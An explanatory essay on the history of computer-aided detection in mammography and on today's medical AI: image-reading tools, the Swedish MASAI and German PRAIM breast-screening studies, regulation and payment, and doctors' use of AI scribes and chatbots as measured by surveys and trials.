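In April 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary American clinics. Their data came from 43 facilities in three states and covered more than 222,000 women screened between 1998 and 2002, 2,351 of whom received a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*.

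Seven of the 43 facilities installed CAD during the study. Six of them reported then using it for every screening mammogram and the seventh for 80 percent, so the facilities that adopted CAD used it almost fully from the start. The table compares the seven before and after installation.

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Women recalled, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 |
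| Biopsies, per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found, per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In situ cancers found, per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

With the software, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, but radiologists found almost exactly as many cancers as before. The mix of cancers may have shifted toward in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk duct where they began, and some of which never do. These cancers often show up as calcifications, which the software was good at marking. Finding more of them may mean catching cancer earlier, or treating women for something that would never have harmed them.

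Fenton's team estimated that clinics using CAD would recall about 157 women and perform 15 biopsies for each additional cancer they detected, which might be in situ. They also calculated overall accuracy, roughly the chance that a radiologist would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. It was 0.87 with CAD and 0.92 without it.

The seven facilities had begun with a lower recall rate than the other 36, which recalled 11.2 women per 100, so some of the rise could have been a drift back towards the average. But their rate ended well above that average. The study gave much weaker evidence on whether CAD helped radiologists miss fewer cancers. The share of cancers they caught rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce, because only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. The researchers thought settling the question would take about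 750,000 mammograms.

MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* quotes the radiologist Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial. Hall found the results surprising and disappointing, but he did not think they doomed the technology. He pointed out that it had taken two or three decades of argument to prove that screening mammography itself saves lives.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

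Lehman and colleagues had a larger sample, newer equipment and a closer comparison. They collected 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Within a year of screening, 3,159 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Share of cancers caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 |
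| In situ cancers found, per 1,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Women recalled, per 100 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

Only the difference in in situ cancers was statistically significant. CAD no longer increased recalls, as it had in Fenton's clinics, but it did not increase the detection of invasive cancers either. Lehman and colleagues did not report biopsies.

Differences between radiologists could distort this comparison, for example if the less experienced ones worked at clinics with CAD. So Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists caught 83.3 percent of cancers with CAD and 89.6 percent without it.

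That result is alarming, but it rests on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 230 of those came from women with cancer, so the difference amounts to about 15 cancers. The radiologists may also have been more likely to use CAD on harder cases. Lehman and colleagues themselves advise caution about the result. The finding that CAD did not help radiologists detect more cancers has much stronger support, since both studies reported it and a 2008 pooled analysis of ten studies also found more recalls without a significant gain in detection.

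### False marks and reading habits

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* blames the false marks, which still averaged between one and two per case. When almost every mark is wrong, a radiologist can take the marks seriously and recall more healthy women, as the radiologists in Fenton's seven facilities seem to have done, or dismiss them, much as doctors click past drug alerts in electronic records. A radiologist who has learned to ignore 2,000 false marks will probably ignore the useful one as well. Lehman and colleagues cite a large test with digital mammograms in which the marks had no effect on radiologists' decisions.

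Neither reaction explains how CAD could make a radiologist miss a cancer. That could happen only if the radiologist is influenced by the areas the software leaves unmarked.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested what happens when the software is wrong. They assembled 60 mammograms, half from women with cancer, and chose the cancers so that the ImageChecker had failed on two-thirds of them. It had marked the right spot on 10, marked only wrong spots on 11, and marked nothing on 9.

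Twenty British film readers, most of them radiologists, judged the 60 cases with the software's output and caught only 52 percent of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison, but they could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were very hard to see. So they had 19 other readers judge the same films without CAD.

| Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
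|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

The gap is widest for cancers the software did not mark. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Even excluding those six, readers recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with CAD (33 percent) than without it (54 percent).

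The two groups were made up of different people and were not randomly assigned. The readers without CAD also did better on the cancers that the software had marked correctly, where its output should have helped, so they may have been more willing to recall patients. That could account for perhaps 9 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers, leaving about 16. The group with CAD is unlikely to have been less qualified, since it had twice as many radiologists.

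Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead a reader. The reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly and miss the cancer, or may notice something doubtful and take the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. Either would be automation bias. The second would also mean using CAD to judge what a spot is, although R2 had designed it only to point out where to look.

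Radiologists can reasonably take some reassurance from an unmarked mammogram. Suppose the software marks 90 percent of the mammograms with cancer and 82 percent of those without, the share of healthy women's cases it marked in the test with 19 radiologists. For a woman with a five in 1,000 chance of cancer, a mark raises the chance to about 5.5 in 1,000, while the absence of a mark lowers it to about 2.8, so an unmarked film is more informative than a marked one. In an earlier British trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's films were more likely to clear her correctly when they had CAD.

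The software tended to miss the cancers that readers also found difficult, so it gave the least help where they most needed it. Povyakalo and colleagues went back to that trial, in which 50 readers had judged 180 women's mammograms with and without CAD and had done no better or worse with it on average. They split the cancers by how many readers had missed them unaided. The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones.

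Povyakalo and colleagues also found that the average combined two opposite effects. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most skilled caught 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and drew the line between the groups after seeing where the effect changed. The loss comes from only six people and 15 cancers, about 90 decisions. Anyone picked out for an unusually good score is also likely to do a little worse the next time, although the researchers argue that this had little influence here.

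The experiments were artificial in other ways. Half of the women in Alberdi's set had cancer, and the readers knew the software from the earlier trial, where it had missed far fewer cancers. Four of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the usual proportion. Software in a clinic would rarely miss so many cancers at once, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But the effect was in the same direction among Lehman's 107 radiologists and in a separate American test, where radiologists were less likely to call a visible mass abnormal if the software had not marked it.

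### The defence of CAD

CAD's supporters had reasonable objections to Fenton's study. The facilities that used CAD all had the same product, in versions from 2002 or earlier, and its maker, R2, had kept improving it. The FDA approved new software in January 1999 that significantly reduced false marks (*P970058 S002*), and another version in April 2000 that was better at finding masses. Radiologists may also need time to learn how to use the marks.

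Later evidence addresses much of this. Fenton's team got similar results after leaving out each facility's first three months with CAD. Lehman and colleagues, who studied digital mammograms up to 2009, still found no improvement after leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software.

CAD did better in a 2008 study by the radiologist Matthew Gromet. A single reader caught more cancers with CAD and recalled only slightly more women, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford to have two radiologists read every mammogram, and that CAD offered a comparable benefit.

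British researchers tested that idea in a randomised trial, since two people read each mammogram in British screening. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes the trial of 31,057 women, which compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that the two methods performed similarly. Two readers catch more small cancers than one, so CAD must have helped in that trial, unless the single readers were unusually skilled.

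This trial is the strongest evidence in CAD's favour because it assigned women at random, whereas Fenton and Lehman could only compare existing clinics and radiologists. But it tested CAD as a substitute for a second reader, which could have freed that reader for other work in a British screening programme. American clinics mostly had one reader already and added the software, so they could gain only if that reader found more cancers. Readers in a trial may also follow the instructions more carefully than radiologists do in routine practice.

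### Lessons for AI

Two breast-screening experts, Joann Elmore of UCLA and Christoph Lee of the University of Washington, warned in February 2022 that medicine was about to repeat the mistake. Elmore and Lee (2022) drew four lessons in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, and AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* summarises them.

If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a cancer, it is unclear who is liable, and Elmore and Lee wanted national legislation to settle this. The FDA was clearing AI tools based on small reader studies and evidence that they were no worse than existing technology such as CAD, so a company could meet the standard by matching software that had failed to help in practice. Elmore and Lee proposed that regulators keep testing AI after clearance, on new sets of images that represent the patients it will be used for.

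They also wanted researchers to study how and when a radiologist should see the AI's output, because they expected automation bias to do most harm when radiologists see the output before forming their own judgement. CAD's history suggests that telling radiologists to read the films first is not enough. The FDA had approved the ImageChecker for use after a first reading, and Alberdi's readers had instructions to look at the films in the normal way first, but they still missed more of the unmarked cancers. Some studies of CAD used a stricter arrangement, in which radiologists had to record an opinion before the marks appeared.

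CAD's failure is weak evidence about the accuracy of newer AI. CAD's engineers chose by hand which features the software should measure, whereas deep-learning systems learn useful features from the images, and some of these systems have now gone through large trials. The findings about radiologists probably apply better to newer AI, since a radiologist can trust an image that either kind of software leaves unmarked.

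Finally, Elmore and Lee argued that insurers should pay for AI only if it improves patients' health, for example by finding more of the dangerous invasive cancers and leaving fewer to appear between screenings. Waiting for such proof could delay a useful tool for years, as Hall's remark about mammography implies, so Elmore and Lee suggested that insurers pay provisionally and review the results at intervals while researchers collect the evidence. This would have been practical for CAD, because the national register that Lehman used already linked mammograms to later cancer diagnoses.

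Medicare did not attach such a condition to its fee for CAD. Many specialists think insurers' payments do the most to drive the adoption of medical software, and *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* uses CAD as its example. It also cites health economists' warning that paying a fee for every use encourages overuse. Clinics kept adding the software after Fenton's results came out in 2007, and by 2012 radiologists were using it on at least 83 percent of the screening mammograms in the register. Medicare stopped paying for it in 2018, according to UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*. By then CAD was costing the American health system more than $400 million a year.

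## AI that reads medical images

In the last years of Medicare's fee for CAD, companies were building image-reading software with deep learning, a method in which a large network of simple calculations learns from labelled examples what a tumour or a fracture looks like. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most.

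The ten years ended in 2026, and the United States now has about 10 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa 2025). The technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of about 600, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones 2026).

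Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance, so demand for scans would have risen with or without AI. These figures therefore show only that AI did not remove enough work to cancel the growth, not that it created work for radiologists.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he now expected radiologists to work with AI. He was at least partly right about image analysis. Several companies sell models that are faster and more accurate than radiologists in benchmark tests, which are standardised comparisons on a fixed set of images. His mistake was to assume that a model that did better on these tests could also do a radiologist's job.

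### Products and users

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices contained 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Roughly 1,230 are for radiology, counting the 1,094 that AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports were authorised by the end of 2025 and another 135 from the first half of 2026. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, compared with 42 in the two decades up to 2015. The oldest radiology device on the list is the ImageChecker, the CAD product from 1998.

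The number of authorised devices is a count of products on sale and a poor measure of adoption. Many of the devices come from scanner manufacturers, including 120 from GE HealthCare, so a hospital may acquire some AI simply by replacing a scanner. Authorisation is also a weak sign of quality. For 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, the company only had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, under a rule that Elmore and Lee had criticised.

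Surveys differ widely on how many radiologists use AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent used it at all. The vendor RT Medical reports that among 215 members of the American Society of Breast Imaging, 47 percent had installed AI that detects breast cancer and 41.8 percent used no diagnostic AI. Lynn Antonopoulos reported for the Radiological Society of North America that 91 percent of radiologists in a network of 20 imaging centres had used AI tools. That network had made a point of installing AI, so its figure probably shows what is possible more than what is typical.

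All three surveys measure adoption, so a radiologist who runs a fracture detector on a few wrist X-rays a week counts the same as one who runs AI on every scan. Depth of use is probably much lower, because most models answer one question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows a lung nodule. Tools for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 percent of the models but cover only a minority of the scans Americans have. To get help with a full day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models.

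### Accuracy in other hospitals

Mousa offered three explanations for the gap between test results and practice: the tools do worse on data other than what their makers tested them on, regulators and insurers resist letting them read images unsupervised, and radiologists spend only a small part of the day reading images.

Developers usually train a model on clear cases, where two or three experts agreed on the diagnosis, and discard dark, blurred or oddly angled images. Many then test it on images from very few places. Of the devices authorised in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested at a single hospital. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at other hospitals, which have different scanners and ways of recording data. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the scan.

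Evidence from 2026 supports Mousa's worry but doesn't settle it. A team at MIT searched for trials of 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. Radiology had the lowest share of any major specialty, at 0.3 percent of its devices, or about three, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. For nearly all other radiology devices, then, a hospital can't look up how well they work on patients like its own, and has to test the tool itself or trust the vendor. Breast screening is the main exception, because large studies there have used AI on hundreds of thousands of women.

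Even an accurate tool can take extra time to use. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detection and triage (sorting scans by urgency) can slow radiologists down because someone has to check whether each detection is real. Radiologists had the same trouble with CAD's false marks.

### Law and insurance

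The FDA separates assistive software, which requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report, from autonomous software, which does not. Makers of autonomous software must also show that it will reject scans it cannot handle, such as blurred ones. Some malpractice insurance contracts now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

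These limits still held in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Companies are now testing these limits with software that drafts the whole report. In June 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to an Aidoc tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced in November that its drafting software had received the same designation. The designation gives a product priority in FDA review, but the company cannot sell the product until it passes that review. In August the FDA was still asking the public how it should regulate devices that use generative AI.

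Since December 2024, the FDA's final guidance has let a company describe planned updates to a model in its original application and make them later without applying again. About 10 percent of the AI devices authorised in 2025 came with such a plan. Mousa's statement that a company must get new approval each time it retrains a model is therefore no longer quite true.

Rules on unsupervised reading explain why a person still signs every report, but not why about half of radiologists used no AI in 2024, because neither the FDA nor insurers object to a radiologist using it as an aid. *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 14 radiologists and AI specialists in Europe and Australia, lists more ordinary barriers: uncertainty about who is liable for an error, hospital computer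 systems that cannot support the software, and physicians who know little about it or fear extra work.

### The rest of the radiologist's day

Mousa's figure for time spent reading comes from a 2012 study that followed radiologists at three hospitals. They spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work.

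A reader of the essay fairly objected that the 36 percent is too low for the radiologists people expect AI to replace. The study's total included meals and personal time, and much of the rest was teaching or hands-on procedures, which many radiologists do not do. Herpfer made the same argument as Mousa in 2026 but had no newer measurement, so the share for a typical radiologist remains uncertain.

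The share of the day that radiologists spend reading scans matters for any forecast of jobs. If AI removed 44 percent of the reading, as it did in a large Swedish trial, a radiologist who reads for 36 percent of the day would save about 16 percent of the day, and one who reads for 60 percent would save about 26 percent. Either saving is large enough to reduce the number of radiologists a hospital needs, if the number of scans stays the same.

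The number of scans rose the last time reading became faster. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 27 percent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 percent more productive on CT within a year. Hospitals across North America made the same change in the early 2000s. From 2000 to 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent, and Mousa found no record of layoffs. Reports came back sooner, so doctors ordered scans they would once have done without. CT use had grown in the same way in the 1970s.

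Hinton was wrong about jobs partly because radiologists spend only part of the day reading images, and partly because the number of scans has grown. These facts don't explain why radiologists use AI on so few images, since a tool that sped up even a third of the day would be well worth having.

### Who pays for an AI reading

By mid-2024 Medicare had assigned payment to only about 10 of the some 950 AI devices on the FDA's list, according to trade reports that IntuitionLabs cites. The devices with a separate fee include software that calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and an eye test for diabetics that needs no clinician to read it. Both supply a result the doctor would not otherwise have had. Software that marks nodules or fractures on a scan usually earns nothing extra, because Medicare already pays a radiologist to look for them.

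Hospitals were paid a fee for using computer-aided detection (CAD), and it spread widely although it did not help radiologists find more cancers. Most newer detection software has no such fee, so hospitals must recover its cost in other ways, such as by reading more scans a day. The lack of a fee probably slows adoption, but it also makes today's adoption figures better evidence than CAD's that buyers find the software useful.

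European screening programmes have a stronger reason to buy AI. They pay two radiologists to read every mammogram, so they keep the savings if AI can replace one of the readings. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could do this.

### Sweden's MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, computers at four screening sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readers or to screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

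In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were told to read the images before switching on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

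The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. The large studies of CAD in American clinics had no random assignment.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, invasive | 270 | 217 |
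| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the AI did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with no significant rise in recalls. Unlike with CAD, they found more invasive cancers as well as more in situ ones.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be aggressive, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science that their rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88.

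The trial does not support the 12 percent reduction presented in the press text that ecancer published, or the "significant decreases" reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by 20 percent or more, and it did so by a narrow margin. That result is still important because it took little more than half the readings.

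Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those that turn up between screenings. If most of the 76 had been fast-growing, the fall in interval cancers would have been much larger. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, it would be about 33. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably ones that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused trouble. Finding a slow invasive cancer two years earlier may still help the woman who has it. The higher share of cancers caught at screening adds little to the argument, because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, dangerous or not. It would still have been 78.4 percent with AI if both groups had had 93 interval cancers.

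The mammograms all came from one manufacturer's machines and most of the readers were experienced, so Mousa's question about performance elsewhere remains open for this software.

Under the usual procedure, two radiologists read every woman's images and check each other. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, software selected which women got a second human reader, and about nine in ten did not. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the images, and that radiologist knows the score was low. Gommers said the results do not support replacing radiologists, since the procedure still needs at least one.

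### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger and closer to ordinary practice, but its evidence is weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used machines from five manufacturers, and 119 radiologists took part. Two radiologists still read every woman's mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use the AI. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI, co-wrote the study.

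The software tags more than half of mammograms as normal in the radiologist's list. It also has a "safety net", an alert that appears only if the radiologist has judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the software rates it highly suspicious. The alert shows the radiologist where to look again.

After statistical correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI, compared with 38.3 without it. The correction matters because some radiologists read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. Before the correction, the gap in cancers found was much smaller, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had clearly more recalls, at 44.5 and 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other corrections, but none can fully replace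 random assignment. In situ cancers made up more than half of the gain. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The radiologists could choose whether to use the AI, so their choices also give a rare measure of how much they used it. All 12 sites had adopted the AI, but radiologists used it for only about 40 percent of readings.

The radiologist has to commit to an answer before the safety net checks it, as in some studies of CAD. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts and recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. About one alert in 11 therefore led to a diagnosis, compared with a far smaller share of CAD's marks. The second reader might have found some of those 204 cancers anyway. Radiologists also rejected more than 1,100 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

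The normal tags may make radiologists less attentive. The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified. Easy images should take less time, so the faster reading alone doesn't show that radiologists paid less attention. But radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software had classed as normal, while those working without it found 25 among 107,164 such mammograms. At the rate without AI, the AI group would have found about 36. The difference is based on few cases and isn't corrected for which images radiologists chose, but it would be expected if some of them trusted the tag. Even if all 16 of the missing cancers were real misses, the safety net probably more than made up for them.

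Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 57 percent and recalls by 15 percent, and radiologists would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than without AI. More than half of the women would have had no human reader, which is a much bigger change than going from two readers to one.

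Denmark has introduced AI into its national breast screening programme rather than only in a trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that detection then rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and reading work fell by a third. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, but the results point in the same direction as the other two studies.

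### Strokes, breast screening and chest X-rays

Stroke alerts were the first deep-learning tools to become common in American hospitals. The FDA authorised the first in 2018, and neuroradiology departments that use AI still use it mainly for strokes. The software looks for a blocked artery or a bleed on a CT scan and alerts the stroke team or moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. Faster readings are valuable because brain tissue dies within minutes, and hospitals earn money from the treatments that follow. Medicare also began a temporary extra payment for stroke-alert software in 2020. Radiologists had to change little, because one of them still reads every scan. The risk is that a bleed the software misses may wait behind scans it flagged.

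AI came later to breast screening programmes that use two readers. It saves them money only if they give up one of the human readings, and the people who run them wanted proof that this was safe. The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in 2021 and reported its main outcome in 2026. Once a national programme has that proof, it can change the procedure for every woman at once, whereas each American hospital decides separately whether to buy stroke alerts.

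Where radiologists are scarce, a medical image might not be read at all without AI. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that countries could use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The task is narrow, and a laboratory test can confirm the disease in anyone the software flags, but people it clears get no such check. In richer countries, where radiologists already read chest X-rays, software that drafts the report does not yet have FDA authorization.

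American breast screening has none of these advantages. Only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI cannot save a second reading. The American radiologist Wendie Berg praised the MASAI trial in Diagnostic Imaging as a case for replacing the second reader in Europe. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) pooled 13 studies, but only two came from American programmes with a single reader, and neither was a randomised trial.

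## AI note-taking and chatbots among doctors

*Ambient scribes*, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, have spread much faster than software that marks suspicious spots on scans. Scribes do a chore that many doctors take home in the evening, whereas the marking software can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every mark. Many doctors also ask chatbots medical questions, which they can do without their employer knowing.

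### From conversation to note

The doctor starts the scribe on a phone or computer at the beginning of the visit, usually after asking the patient's permission. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation of one such tool in England, describes the steps. Microphones pick up the conversation, and the software transcribes it, separating the speakers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then rewrites the transcript as a structured note. Ideally the note leaves out talk about the weather but keeps the patient's later remark about having stopped a tablet. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

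Doctors ask chatbots questions that come up during the day, such as whether a drug is safe for someone with failing kidneys. Some use a general chatbot like ChatGPT, while others use one built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, which searches journals and guidelines and cites them in its answers.

Doctors can catch an AI scribe's mistakes more easily than a chatbot's. They were at the visit, so they can compare the scribe's draft with what they remember. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so checking an answer means opening the references, which takes longer than reading the answer.

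### What the AMA's surveys count

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, has surveyed doctors about AI three times. According to its press release for the latest survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81 percent of those surveyed use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. Other reports of the same survey give 72 percent.

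In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), doctors ticked which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Seventy-two percent ticked at least one, 19 percent reported none, and 9 percent were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA adds the unsure doctors to the users to get 81 percent. It labels this total "any awareness or use" in its report but describes it all as use in its press release.

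| Survey | Ticked at least one use | Unsure what the practice offers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38% | not asked | 38% |
| 2024 | 48% | 18% | 66% |
| 2026 | 72% | 9% | 81% |

The share of actual users is a better measure of adoption than the sums, and the two would lead to different forecasts. The share of users rose by 10 points and then by 24, so growth was speeding up. The sums rose by 28 points and then by 15, which looks like growth slowing towards a ceiling. The share of users is still a rough measure, because the AMA lengthened the list from 15 uses to 17 and in 2026 began to include partly completed questionnaires.

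Doctors use AI for reading and writing far more than for diagnosis.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
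| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Looking up research ranked fourth among these uses in 2024 and first in 2026. But this use overlaps with diagnosis, since a doctor who asks a chatbot what the guidelines recommend for a puzzling patient could tick either box.

Doctors ticked an average of 2.3 uses. The ticks don't show how often a doctor uses AI, so one who asks a chatbot a single question a month counts the same as one who uses an AI scribe for every patient.

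### Pilots and routine use

In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025) surveyed 67 American non-profit health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) in autumn 2024, and 43 completed the survey. Ambient notes were the only one of the 37 listed uses for which all 43 reported "adoption activities".

"Adoption activities" included developing or piloting a tool. Only 6 of the 43 systems (14 percent) had fully deployed AI scribes. Another 20 had deployed them in limited areas, and 17 were still developing or piloting them. If adoption means first regular use, 26 of the 43 (60 percent) had adopted scribes. More systems had fully deployed other AI tools: 17 for imaging and 20 for early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

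Among health systems working on documentation tools, 53 percent reported a high degree of success with them, compared with 19 percent for diagnostic AI. Most respondents were chief information officers or held similar posts, and they had probably helped to choose the tools.

Poon and colleagues asked each health system for one response and did not count clinicians. The best available figures come from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, in which Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed five academic centres for more than two years. Of the 8,581 clinicians in the study, 21 percent adopted a scribe, according to HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026). Only 32 percent of those adopters used it in more than half of their visits. So even at hospitals that had adopted scribes, only about 7 percent of clinicians used one in most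 visits.

Use has grown since the study began. One large Massachusetts health system had 18 physicians using AI note-taking in July 2023, more than 800 users a year later and more than 3,000 routine users by April 2025, according to Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout* (2025). The early growth mostly reflects how many places the pilot offered, much as the first counts of CT scanners reflected how many the factories could build.

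### Time saved and burnout

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports the first randomised trial of AI scribes. The trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competitor called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes for two months from November 2024. Doctors using Nabla cut their writing time per note by 9.5 percent relative to doctors without a scribe, while those using DAX had no significant change. With only about 80 doctors in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small saving from DAX.

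Both groups with a scribe reported a lighter workload than the group without. The conclusion of a second randomised trial, in Wisconsin, was that scribes reduced exhaustion but did not significantly increase doctors' sense of professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. The doctors there also spent less time on notes. The press release from the hospital, UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, is more upbeat than that conclusion.

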